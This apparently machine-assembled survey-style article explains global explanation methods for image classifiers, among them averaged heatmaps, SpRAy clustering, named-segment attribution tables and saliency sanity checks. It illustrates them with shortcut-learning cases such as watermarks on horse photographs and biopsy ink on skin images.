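# Named segments and concepts in global explanations of vision models

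## What an audit of an image classifier needs to know

A global explanation of a vision model describes what the model relies on across a whole class of images or a whole dataset, while a local explanation covers one decision on one image. Both belong to explainable AI, the research field that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. The models are mostly image classifiers, programs that take a photograph and return a label from a fixed list ("horse", "zebra", "fire engine"). Developers build them for uses such as medical diagnosis and driving, and whoever has to approve one wants to know more than how often it is right. An audit checks, usually before deployment, whether a classifier relies on features it should not use.

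Researchers disagree about how to write a global explanation for images, because the same thing varies in position, size and colour from one photograph to the next. Some think the explanation must use named pieces of images or named properties such as "striped". Others try to avoid names, or add them only at the end.

### How a classifier arrives at a label

A classifier receives a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. A common input size is 224 by 224, or 50,176 pixels. The colour values pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The numbers computed at one layer for a given image are that layer's activations. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) writes the whole process as $\hat{y} = g(f(x))$, where a feature extractor $f$ turns the image $x$ into features and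 a classifier head $g$ turns the features into a prediction $\hat{y}$. The head computes a number for each class, called the class score, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

An auditor can examine a classifier's activations as well as an image's pixels. In a convolutional network (a long-established design for images), a layer's activations form a block with a width, a height and a number of channels. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) flattens this block into a list of $m$ numbers, so that each image becomes a point in an $m$-dimensional space. An auditor can then ask how the horse score changes when the point moves a little in a given direction.

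Training adjusts the network until its scores match the labels on the training images, whether or not a person would approve of the features it uses. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the intended use is a shortcut. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, give several examples from earlier work, such as snow in the background as a sign of a husky and a surgeon's ink marks on the skin as a sign of melanoma. They also explain that ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts because developers usually draw the test images from the same source as the training images, so a classifier that uses a shortcut scores well on both. More varied test data would help, but such data are hard to collect, and some shortcuts usually appear with the subject, as water does in photographs of boats.

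### What a heatmap records

The usual tool for examining a classifier beyond its accuracy is the heatmap, also known as a saliency map or pixel attribution. It gives each pixel of one image a number for its influence on the classifier's score for one class, and the numbers are displayed as colours over the image. Gradient methods take the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes slightly. Relevance propagation divides the class score among the pixels by working backwards through the classifier, layer by layer. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which the portions add up to the score, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$, where $R_p$ is the portion of pixel $p$ and $f(x)$ here is the score. Occlusion methods cover or alter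 parts of the image and record how much the score changes.

A heatmap is a local explanation. In *Global explainability in aligned image modalities*, Engelmann, Storkey and Bernabeu (2021) define a local explanation as one that identifies what the model treats as evidence in a particular image, and a global explanation as one that identifies what the model tends to focus on whenever it makes a particular kind of prediction. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, call an explanation of a class of predictions global, which is the more convenient convention for audits, but Wan and colleagues reserve "global" for explanations of the entire model and call class-level explanations "semi-local".

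### The horse and the watermark

Suppose that a developer has trained a classifier on photographs from the web, and that many of the horse pictures come from a photographer who stamps a watermark on his work. The classifier does well on the test set. The auditor suspects that it may recognise horses partly by the watermark. (The suspicion is not far-fetched: Lapuschkin and colleagues found a classifier with this fault, trained on a public photograph collection named PASCAL VOC.)

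She computes a heatmap for one horse photograph, and the brightest patch lies over the watermark. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that in extreme cases a single test image is enough to expose this kind of misbehaviour. But her question was about horse photographs in general, and one heatmap doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the watermark wherever there is one or only where the horse is small or half hidden. A second heatmap with no bright patch over the watermark would not show that the classifier ignores watermarks, because a model can exploit a shortcut consistently without every explanation revealing it (Hinns and Martens, 2025, *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*).

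Engelmann and colleagues give two reasons why looking at more heatmaps is a poor way to audit a classifier. Image datasets contain tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of pictures, too many for anyone to look at them all. And because both the images and the heatmaps are noisy, a person who looks at only a handful is prone to confirmation bias. She may dismiss a real pattern because she did not expect it, or accept a spurious one because it fits her expectations.

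Looking at more heatmaps also would not give an auditor a measure of how important a concept is to a class. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with heatmaps of two cat photographs, in one of which the ears are brighter. The maps contain no value for the importance of ears to the class "cat", only numbers at positions, and a person has to notice which positions in each picture show ears. Even within one picture, the viewer has to infer why a patch is bright. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) observes that a highlighted region can contain several attributes, and that the highlight does not specify which of them matters or whether the presence or absence of a feature supports the label. A bright patch over the watermark might reflect the lettering, the pale colour, or a sharp edge near the border of the picture.

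The auditor needs to end up with a statement such as "watermarks raise the horse score". It names a kind of thing, a class and a direction of influence, and it covers photographs she has not looked at. She can check it by erasing the watermarks and computing the scores again. Two recent papers give examples of much the same form. Vasu and Mangannavar (2026), in *GLARE*, a system for querying a global explanation in ordinary language, expect users to ask whether a model relies on background snow to classify wolves. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, ask how far a long, heavy, curved beak is responsible when a model identifies a wood stork. None of these three examples includes pixel coordinates, and it is hard to see how an auditor would use them.

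### Why tables do not raise the problem

For data in tables, the step from local to global is short. Take a bank's table of loan applicants, one row per applicant, with income in column 3. An attribution method gives every cell in a row a number for its influence on that applicant's credit score. Write $a_{ij}$ for the number in row $i$ and column $j$. With $N$ applicants, the average size of the influence of column $j$ is

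$$\bar{a}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |a_{ij}|$$

and $\bar{a}_3$ is a reasonable first answer to the question of how much the model relies on income. (The bars drop the sign, so that an income that helps one applicant and an income that hurts another do not cancel.) Hinns and Martens, in the 2024 paper, describe averaging of this sort as a common way to turn local explanations of tabular data into a simple global one. It works because column 3 means income in every row. Whoever built the table settled that before anyone trained a model. Some methods cut finer than the column: *Melody* (2020) also treats ranges of values as features, for instance "precipitation of at least 90%". The column still fixes what the range is a range of.

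The same formula can be applied to heatmaps, with pixels in place of columns, but the result is much harder to interpret. Pixel (40, 60) is a horse's eye in one photograph, grass in the next and part of a stable door in a third, so its average attribution combines values for unrelated things.

Averaging heatmaps can understate the influence of a feature whose position varies between photographs. In an invented example, every horse photograph carries a watermark, which appears in each of the four corners equally often. In every heatmap, the watermark has a value of 0.8, the other three corners have a value of 0, and the horse's body, always in the middle, has a value of 0.4. The watermark therefore has twice the influence of the body in every photograph. In the average heatmap, however, each corner has a value of 0.2 and the middle has 0.4, so the order is reversed, and an auditor who saw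 only the average would probably pass the classifier. Hinns and Martens raise this objection to using a single averaged map. If the watermark had always been in the same corner, the average would have shown it at 0.8.

The trouble comes from objects appearing in different places across photographs, rather than from pixels themselves. Engelmann and colleagues call images *aligned* if each pixel position corresponds to the same relative position on the object. Retinal scans are aligned once the right eyes have been flipped to match the left, and brain scans are aligned once software has registered them to each other. Chest X-rays are nearly aligned without any processing. In aligned images, a pixel behaves rather like a column in a table of data, but everyday photographs are rarely aligned.

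Pixels have other drawbacks as units, even where they stay in place. A single pixel means nothing to a human, as *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) states, so an explanation has to group pixels. Grouping also saves computation. SHAP, a popular attribution method that credits each feature with its average contribution across combinations of the other features, needs $2^F$ runs of the classifier to compute an exact answer for $F$ features. This is infeasible for 50,176 pixels, but a dozen groups require only 4,096 runs.

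### Segments, names and concepts

A segment is a set of pixels in one image that a method treats as a unit. The crudest segments are equal squares. Better ones follow the contents of the picture. A method can make these by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour, or by using a trained segmentation network such as the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects and their parts.

Most of these segments have an outline but no label, and SAM doesn't supply labels by default. An unlabeled segment makes a single heatmap easier to read, because the auditor can say how much influence the whole patch had. But it is no more useful than a pixel for comparisons across photographs, because the segment numbers don't correspond from one photograph to the next. Segment 14 may be an ear in one and a fence post in another.

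A named segment has a semantic label that can recur in other images. Hinns and Martens, in their 2025 paper, define it as a pair $(k, M)$, where $k$ is a name and $M$ is a mask, a grid the size of the image with 1 at each pixel in the segment and 0 elsewhere. Like a column heading, the name groups masks from different images, so two masks named "watermark" count as the same kind of thing even if one is a large stamp at the top left and the other a small one at the bottom right. Rathore and Tadepalli use this approach on photographs of birds. They name each segment after a body part, then combine the results across images to produce statements about heads, wings and beaks.

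Named segments differ from table columns in two ways. Every row of the bank's table has an entry in column 3, but many horse photographs have no watermark, so a method needs a rule for counting those. A segment's name can also be wrong, because a person or a second model has to supply it, whereas a column heading is true by construction.

A concept is a property that people can recognise and name, such as an object, a part of an object, a material, a colour or a texture. Some concepts that an auditor might want to name have no outline. A mask suits a watermark, which fills a neat region, but it suits "striped" or "shot at dusk" poorly. Kim and colleagues describe the general problem as translating between the model's space of pixels and activations and the human space of concepts. An explanation's vocabulary is the set of concept names in which it may be stated.

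### The claim under test

The contrast between tables and photographs suggests that attributions can be pooled only over units that keep their identity from one input to the next. Table columns and pixels in aligned scans meet this condition, as do named segments if their labels are correct, but pixels in everyday photographs and unnamed segments do not.

The claim requires identity, which is less than a name. A direction in a layer's activations is the same direction for every image that passes through the network, whether or not anyone has a word for it, so it could in principle serve as a unit of pooling with no label attached. Words have to come in somewhere, since the auditor must eventually write "watermarks" in a report, but they could come in late. Most of the disagreement is over when, and over who or what supplies them. There are four positions:

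- Pool the heatmaps as they are, by averaging them or by grouping those that look alike, and let a person work out what each group has in common.
- Name the segments first, then pool the attributions, or the effects of removing segments, under each name.
- Define each concept by a set of example images, and measure how the class score responds along a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in a layer's activations that separates those examples from other images.
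- Extract recurring patterns from the model's activations first and name them afterwards, since an extracted vector is, as Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, stress, a mere array of numbers until someone identifies the image content that triggers it.

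## Pooling heatmaps without naming anything

An auditor who lists names before looking at any heatmaps can only find what is on the list. For horse photographs, she might list "mane", "hooves", "saddle" and perhaps "watermark". For aeroplanes, she would be unlikely to think of "the strip of repeated pixels that the preprocessing adds above and below the picture". Lapuschkin and colleagues found a neural network that recognised aeroplanes partly by such a strip, and they found it by sorting heatmaps without deciding in advance what to look for. The best argument for pooling heatmaps as they are is that the method assumes nothing about what the classifier uses, so it doesn't miss a fault just because nobody had a name for it. It also needs no segmentation network, so it isn't affected by such a network's mistakes.

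### Averaging where position carries meaning

The simplest way to pool heatmaps is to average them pixel by pixel, which makes sense if the images are aligned. Engelmann and colleagues tried this on wide-field photographs of the retina from a Japanese hospital. They trained a small network to detect three diseases, and for each disease $l$ they computed

$$E^l = \frac{1}{n(l)} \sum_{i=1}^{n(l)} \hat{p}_i(l)\, E_i^l$$

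where $E_i^l$ is the heatmap of image $i$ for that disease, $\hat{p}_i(l)$ is the probability that the network gave to the disease, and $n(l)$ is the number of images that really show it. The weighting matters because heatmaps are very noisy for images on which the network is unsure.

The average heatmaps mostly matched where doctors would expect each disease to appear. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and its map was brightest around the optic disc, the bright spot where the nerve meets the retina. The map for diabetic retinopathy also centred on the disc but spread further across the retina, as the disease does. The map for retinal detachment was brightest in the upper right, where detachments are more common. The exceptions were some weight at the left and right edges of the retina in the glaucoma map, and some in the bottom right corner of the detachment map, where the picture shows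 no retina.

Nobody had to outline or label anything in the photographs to get these maps. But a reader can interpret them only because each position already has an anatomical name, much as each column in the bank's table has a heading.

To check whether the network used the bright regions, Engelmann and colleagues replaced more and more of every image with random noise, starting with the least important 5% of the average map, until they had replaced the whole image. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network ranks an image with the disease above one without it (0.5 is guessing). With half of each image replaced, the AUC had barely dropped for any disease. For glaucoma, the most important 5% of the image was enough for an AUC above 0.8, compared with 0.92 for the whole image.

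They also ran the test in the other direction, starting from pure noise and restoring the least important regions first. The first 5% restored lay outside the retina and should have been useless, but the model reached AUCs of 0.6 to 0.7 with it. Engelmann and colleagues take this as a possible data artefact, still unexplained, that someone should investigate before deployment. An auditor can use an average map to find such a region, but outside the retina there is no anatomy to help her interpret it.

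For unaligned photographs, they suggest detecting the object first and cropping the picture around it. This would line up the horses but also cut off the corner with the watermark, so it seems a poor idea for an audit meant to find shortcuts in the background.

Everyday photographs are sometimes aligned by accident. For the classifier that used the watermark, Lapuschkin and colleagues stretched the heatmaps of horse photographs to the same shape and averaged them. Relevance was concentrated along the bottom and in the bottom left corner, where the watermarks were, so a plain average would have been enough to reveal the problem here.

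### Sorting the heatmaps into clusters

An average merges all the images of a class, including those that the classifier handles in quite different ways. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, first sorts the heatmaps into groups of similar ones. It has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used relevance propagation, but the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes that in principle any explanation method will do.
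2. Shrink all heatmaps to the same small grid, adding up the relevance within each cell. They used 20 by 20 cells and report much the same results for grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
3. Link each heatmap to the $k$ heatmaps most similar to it, and look for groups with many links inside and few to the outside. For $n$ images they set $k = \log(n)$.
4. Have a person inspect the groups that stand out.

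The third step is spectral clustering, and it also estimates how many groups there are. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, let $W$ be the table of these values, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix that holds each heatmap's number of links. The matrix $L = D - W$ then has a useful property. For any list $v$ with one number per heatmap,

$$v^\top L v = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} (v_i - v_j)^2$$

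which is zero only if linked heatmaps always have equal numbers. Each group with no links to the rest can have its own number, so $L$ has as many zero eigenvalues as there are separate groups. Real heatmaps rarely separate so cleanly, and in practice one looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump, the eigengap.

An auditor can also use the eigenvalues to decide which classes to inspect first, since a class with a clear gap in its eigenvalues probably contains several distinct strategies. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) scales the method up and draws the result as a two-dimensional map for visual inspection. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around him, and researchers use his name for classifiers that get the right answer from a shortcut. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*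 (2025) adds a mean heatmap for each well-separated group of brain scans, so the inspector doesn't have to go through hundreds of heatmaps.

### The watermark in PASCAL VOC

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on the PASCAL VOC photographs. Fisher vectors are an older technique that summarises the edges and textures in different areas of a picture. The two classifiers were almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier, so nobody could have told from the scores that they worked differently.

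SpRAy split the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps into four groups. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider. In another, it lay on hurdles and other riding-competition equipment. In the last two, one of portrait photographs and one of landscape photographs, it lay on the watermark, a source tag from an online collection of horse pictures. About a fifth of the horse images carried the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues also clustered the photographs themselves, which grouped them by similar scenes and colours. The neural network's heatmaps formed a single connected cloud. So the watermark groups came from how the Fisher vector classifier worked, not just from what the dataset contained.

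They confirmed the finding by editing pictures. After they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. It also labelled a picture of a sports car in a meadow "horse" after they pasted the tag onto it.

The horse result is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the watermark from looking through heatmaps by hand. The aeroplane result is better evidence, since they had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the fault. The neural network needed square inputs, so the preprocessing filled the gaps by repeating the pixels at the edge of the photograph, which for aeroplanes usually produced plain blue bands. SpRAy put a small set of aeroplane heatmaps with bright top and bottom borders in a separate cluster. Filling the gaps with random noise instead lowered the aeroplane score sharply,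 and filling them with sky blue raised it even for photographs without an aeroplane. The network did not rely mainly on the bands, which may be why nobody had noticed them.

Both shortcuts stayed in roughly the same place across pictures. The Fisher vector classifier also encodes each area of the picture separately, and Lapuschkin and colleagues suspect that this encouraged it to learn cues tied to a position. Neither case shows how well SpRAy would detect shortcuts whose position varies.

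### The same watermark in four corners

Hinns and Martens argue that if a watermark appeared in different places, SpRAy would likely return a separate cluster for each place rather than one for watermarks, because it compares heatmaps position by position. They do not test this, although the same paper includes an experiment with watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs. There is a hint of the problem in the PASCAL VOC result, where one tag produced two clusters, presumably because resizing portrait and landscape pictures to the same grid put the tag in different cells.

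The average map does even worse than in the earlier four-corner example if only some of the photographs carry the mark. Suppose that 20 of 100 horse photographs do, 5 in each corner. Wherever it appears it takes 40% of the heatmap's total, and the horse, always in the middle, takes the rest. The average map then has

$$\frac{5 \times 40\% + 95 \times 0\%}{100} = 2\%$$

in each corner and 92% in the middle. Most auditors would take the 2% for noise. A table with a row named "watermark", as in the Segment Attribution Tables of Hinns and Martens, would show 40% for the 20 images concerned. Averaged over all 100 images the row would show 8%, which is exactly the sum of the four corners. The average map has therefore kept all of the watermark's relevance, but it has lost the fact that the four corners belong together and that the relevance comes from only a fifth of the images.

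A different summary recovers part of this without names. Engelmann and colleagues point out that a mean can't distinguish relevance spread evenly over a region from relevance concentrated in a different spot in each image. They propose also mapping the variance or the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values). In the example, each corner has a standard deviation of about 8.7 percentage points around its mean of 2, which suggests that a few images have a great deal of relevance there. The interquartile range would be zero, so it wouldn't reveal the watermark.

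SpRAy does better than the average here. Suppose the grid has one cell for the horse and one for each corner. Two heatmaps with the watermark in the same corner are then identical. With $k = 4$ (the logarithm of 100 is about 4.6), each watermarked heatmap links only to the four others from its own corner, which gives four clusters of five images. The mean heatmap of each cluster has the full 40% in one corner. An auditor who looks at all four will probably see that they show the same thing.

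But she has to see it herself, because the distances don't show it. A heatmap with the watermark at the top left differs from one with the watermark at the bottom right by 40 points in each of two corners, a distance of $\sqrt{40^2 + 40^2} \approx 57$. It differs from a heatmap without a watermark by 40 points in one corner and 40 in the middle, which is also a distance of about 57. If the 20 watermarks were in 20 different places, there would be no cluster to find. So the objection of Hinns and Martens seems right in principle, but it matters most when a shortcut can appear almost anywhere.

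### Clustering by channel instead of position

Defenders of clustering have a good reply, which is that nothing forces them to cluster pixels. Relevance propagation can stop at a deep layer and record how much relevance each of that layer's activations received. Adding up the relevance within each channel then removes position altogether. If the network has a channel that responds to lettering, that channel will receive a large share in all 20 watermarked photographs, whichever corner the watermark is in, and the 20 can form one cluster. (Other methods go further and extract concepts from the activations themselves.)

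Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give another reason to expect deep layers to work better. A colour cast and a background texture can cover the same pixels, so a heatmap cannot separate them, but they may well activate different channels. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy because many methods for correcting a classifier require labels that state which training images contain the shortcut, and it was the only broadly suitable alternative to manual labelling that they knew of. They tried it on nine versions of five image datasets with known shortcuts and got no usable labels for four of the nine versions.

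In one of those four, the shortcut was a watermark that was always in the lower right corner of a face image and was usually bolder if the person was smiling. The obstacle was more likely the rarity of exceptions than the watermark's position, which can't have been a problem because it never changed. Only 2% of the images in each class broke the pattern, which left eight such training images per class. In another version of the same dataset, where half of the unsmiling faces had the bold watermark, SpRAy did produce usable labels. Labelling every image is harder than auditing, though, because an auditor needs to notice only one suspicious cluster.

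The tuning is more worrying. Delzer and Bender tried different layers, several kinds of preprocessing and four clustering algorithms, and for some datasets they found acceptable clusters only after an extensive search. They doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have reproduced the result. This weakens the main argument for working without names, because an auditor may have to know what she is looking for in order to choose the settings.

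Someone still has to name the clusters. SpRAy only groups images, and Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote descriptions such as "detect a horse and rider" after looking at the groups. Such a description can be wrong. Both of their classifiers recognised horses more reliably in photographs with hurdles, but the heatmaps showed that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles. The neural network used the riders' knees and the horses, photographed from the front in mid-jump. "Hurdle" would have been a natural name for what the two classifiers had in common, but it would have misdescribed the neural network.

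So the disagreement with those who name segments first is partly about when to name them. Naming late allows for findings like the aeroplane strip, which nobody would have listed in advance. But it also means that no name is available during pooling, when it could have grouped the four corners together.

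## Averaging attribution over named segments

Some researchers have a person or a segmentation model mark and name the parts of every photograph. A program then averages the heatmap values for all parts with the same name, much as it would average the values in a column of a table.

### Ink on skin photographs

The simplest version uses a single name. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, measured how much a network that diagnoses skin lesions relies on the ink that marks the place for a biopsy. They trained a segmentation network to find the inked pixels, and for each image $X$ they computed

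$$m(X) = \frac{1}{|A(X)|} \sum_{(i,j) \in A(X)} g_{ij}(X)$$

where $A(X)$ is the set of inked pixels and $g_{ij}(X)$ is the heatmap value at pixel $(i,j)$. The average of $m(X)$ over a validation set, which is a set of images kept out of training, is the global saliency of ink.

This average makes sense only if the heatmaps share a scale. Pfau and colleagues therefore also defined a version based on ranks,

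$$n(X) = \frac{|P(X) \cap A(X)|}{|P(X)|}$$

where $P(X)$ is the set of brightest pixels, in their experiments the top 2%. The result is the share of the brightest pixels that are ink, and it stays the same if every value in the heatmap doubles. Unlike the mean, though, it depends on the amount of ink. If ink covers a tenth of the picture, about a tenth of the brightest pixels will be ink by chance.

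The dataset had 12,563 photographs in seven diagnostic classes. Ink appeared in 48% of the photographs of moles but in 76% of those of actinic keratosis, a scaly patch of sun-damaged skin, so a network could learn to use ink to help predict the diagnosis. Pfau and colleagues trained one network on this baseline set, a second on an unbiased set with ink in 66% of the photographs of every class, and a third on inked photographs only. They expected the attribution on ink to differ more between classes for the baseline network. The variance between classes was 0.007 for the baseline network and 0.003 for the unbiased network, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.33).

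They found a stronger pattern in the network's mistakes. They computed accuracy on subsets of the validation images, raising the limit on attribution to ink from one subset to the next. As the limit rose, accuracy increased for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis (a harmless dark growth), with a rank correlation of 0.81, and fell for the other classes, with a correlation of −0.89. The subsets overlap, so these correlations are probably stronger than separate samples would give. Still, one would expect this pattern if the network treated ink as evidence for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis, since ink would then improve accuracy on those two classes and reduce it on the others.

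Pfau and colleagues also ran a test without heatmaps, in which they replaced everything except the ink with the average colour of the picture. The baseline network kept its prediction for 52% of the images. The unbiased network switched to "Other" for 79%, which is a more sensible answer when no lesion is visible.

In the heatmaps, melanoma had some of the highest attribution on ink, although only 58% of the melanoma photographs contained ink, compared with 74% of those of basal cell carcinoma. Pfau and colleagues suggest this is because ink looks like the pigment in a melanoma, but they have not confirmed it.

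With Grad-CAM, a heatmap method based on the last convolutional layer, the rank-based version showed much the same bias as the mean did. It did not show the bias with competitive gradient × input, a variant of multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient, where the baseline network had about as much attribution on ink as the other two networks. Yet in a preliminary test, this combination was the best predictor of the baseline network's errors.

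### Why one number is hard to read

Suppose the global saliency of ink is 15. Hinns and Martens argue that this number means little by itself, because it depends on the heatmap method, the dataset and the classifier. It becomes useful when compared with another number, such as the value for the lesion or the value for ink in a different classifier.

Attribution values from different classifiers may not be directly comparable. Pfau and colleagues could not distinguish the unbiased network from the ink-only network by the confidence of their predictions, but their attribution values had clearly different distributions. They concluded that the values need to be normalised separately for each network. Comparing named segments within one heatmap avoids this problem because every value comes from the same classifier and image.

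### Segment Attribution Tables

Hinns and Martens extend the method to many names at once. Their Segment Attribution Table (SAT) has one row for each named segment in an image. If segment $i$ has the mask $M_i$ and the heatmap is $A$, its mean attribution is

$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{Z_i} \sum_{x,y} (M_i)_{x,y} A_{x,y}$$

with $Z_i$ standing for the segment's size in pixels. The table records the absolute value $|\bar{a}_i|$.

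Taking the absolute value after averaging lets opposite signs within a segment cancel. For example, a segment with the values 0.04, −0.04, 0.04 and −0.04 has a mean of 0, so it ranks below a segment with four values of 0.01, whose mean is 0.01. If the absolute values were taken first, the mixed-sign segment would rank higher, with a mean of 0.04. Hinns and Martens want segments whose pixels have the same sign to rank above segments with mixed signs.

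$|\bar{a}_i|$ is the same whether the segment raises the score or lowers it. The auditor would also have to keep the signed mean to support a statement such as "watermarks raise the horse score".

Because $\bar{a}_i$ is an average per pixel, a small segment can also outrank a large one that contributes more in total. For example, a watermark of 1,000 pixels averaging 0.030 ranks above a horse's body of 20,000 pixels averaging 0.004, although their totals are 30 and 80. The table therefore also includes each segment's total attribution, size and position in the picture.

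Each segment also gets a local rank, with rank 1 for the highest mean attribution in that image. Ranks make tables from different images easier to compare because they don't depend on how large a heatmap's values are overall.

### Two ways to combine the tables

Hinns and Martens define two ways to average a name's attributions when the name is missing from some images. *Relative aggregation* averages over only the images in which the name occurs. *Absolute aggregation* gives the name an attribution of zero in each image where it is missing, then averages over all images.

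In the following invented example, only one of three horse photographs has a watermark.

| Segment | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| watermark | 0.030 | none | none | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| eyes | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| mane | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Relative aggregation ranks the watermark first, at 0.030 against 0.012 for the eyes. Absolute aggregation averages the watermark's 0.030 over three images, which gives 0.010, so the eyes rank first. Both rankings are correct: relative aggregation measures how strongly the classifier responds to a watermark when there is one, while absolute aggregation measures how much watermarks matter across the class.

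For local ranks, absolute aggregation places a name missing from an image one rank below that image's last segment. The watermark then has ranks 1, 3 and 3, which gives it the same average rank as the mane, 2.33. An auditor who saw only these averages would have no reason to treat the two differently, even though the watermark's attribution in the one photograph that contains it is six times the mane's average.

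Relative aggregation is better for finding a rare shortcut. Under absolute aggregation, a watermark that averages 0.030 in the images containing it ranks above eyes, at 0.012, only if it appears in more than 40% of the photographs. If it appeared in a fifth of them, as the tag in the PASCAL VOC horse photographs did, its average would be 0.006. But relative aggregation can rank a segment first because of one unusual photograph or one wrong mask, so the auditor also needs to know how many images each average covers. Hinns and Martens print this number beside the segment's name in their diagrams.

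A second weakness of absolute aggregation is that it favours segments that the segmentation model finds more often. Suppose that a dog's eyes and ears both have an average attribution of 0.012 wherever the model finds them, but that it finds eyes in 95 of 100 photographs and ears in 60. Absolute aggregation gives 0.0114 for the eyes and 0.0072 for the ears, although the classifier treats them alike. A photograph counts as zero both when the ears aren't visible and when the segmentation model misses them.

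### Chihuahuas

Hinns and Martens first applied the tables to a classifier with no known fault, VGG16, a widely used convolutional network trained on the photograph collection ImageNet. They chose 100 photographs each of chihuahuas, fire engines and zebras, leaving out mislabelled or ambiguous ones. They used ChatGPT to list twelve typical parts for each class, removed parts that would be too abstract or too hard to detect, and used a segmentation model to look for the rest in every photograph. They made the heatmaps with Deep Taylor decomposition, a form of relevance propagation.

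For chihuahuas, the parts of the face ranked highest, with the eyes first. The ears and the head did not differ significantly from each other. This ranking seems reasonable for photographs in which the dog mostly faces the camera, but there is no known correct ranking to compare it with.

Six heatmap methods produced similar rankings for the chihuahuas. Hinns and Martens warn that this agreement is partly an effect of absolute aggregation, so it is not fully independent confirmation. A part that the segmentation model rarely found ranks low whichever heatmap method is used.

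### Climbers without rocks

The second experiment used the Biased Action Recognition (BAR) dataset, which has 1,941 training photographs and 654 test photographs of six actions. In the training photographs, each action appears in a typical setting, with climbers on rock walls and divers under water. The test photographs show the same actions in other settings. Hinns and Martens trained one small network on only the training photographs. They trained a second network of the same design on the training photographs and some of the test photographs, randomly cropping and flipping the images.

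They compared the seven most influential segments for climbing, diving and fishing. The second network gave more attribution to the person in all three classes, and generally less to rock, water and sea. Even so, "person" came first in only one of the six rankings (one per class for each network).

The change is in the hoped-for direction, but the second network differed in both the added photographs and the cropping and flipping, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The finding of Pfau and colleagues also applies here, since attribution values from two networks may be on different scales. The order of the segments within each network is therefore safer to interpret than the size of the difference between the networks.

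### Zebras with watermarks

Hinns and Martens designed the third experiment to have a known answer. They took photographs of horses and zebras from ImageNet and placed a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra photographs. The watermarks varied in text but not in colour or size. They trained several networks on sets with different proportions of watermarked zebras, then tested each network on clean and watermarked versions of the same images. They made the heatmaps with LRP-Z, another form of relevance propagation, and included "watermark" in the list of twelve names.

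The tables showed a strong influence of the watermark once about 15% of the zebra images had one, which is only 7.5% of all training images because there were equally many horses. The difference in accuracy between clean and watermarked test images stayed fairly small up to 25%, where it was 3.6 percentage points and the watermark already had an average rank of about 2.3 among the twelve segments. With more watermarks, the rank improved only to about 1.5, but the difference in accuracy grew to 50 points. By then the network had learned to call an image a zebra if it had a watermark and a horse otherwise.

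So the tables revealed the shortcut before it had much effect on accuracy. Hinns and Martens attribute this to the network learning both the watermark and real features of the animals. The eyes, for instance, still ranked high in many networks. An auditor could hardly have used the accuracy test anyway, because it requires a watermarked copy of the test set, which nobody would make without already suspecting watermarks.

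The experiment was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the tables came from the watermarked test images. The shortcut was therefore rare in training but common in the test. In an ordinary sample of zebra photographs from the 15% condition, only about 15 in 100 would have a watermark. Relative aggregation should still work on such a sample, but the average would be based on far fewer images.

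### Heatmaps that do not depend on the classifier

An average over named segments has the same faults as the heatmaps it is computed from. If a heatmap method highlights eyes in every photograph because eyes have sharp edges, eyes will appear important in the table, and adding more photographs will only make the result look more certain.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for whether a heatmap depends on what the classifier has learned:

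- In the *model parameter test*, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output downwards, and compared the new heatmaps with the original ones.
- In the *data test*, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

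A heatmap that hardly changes when the network's weights are randomized cannot explain what the network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a classifier. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later found that a bug in the original code had made the guided backpropagation maps look even more constant than they are, but confirmed that the maps do not change when the last layer is randomized.

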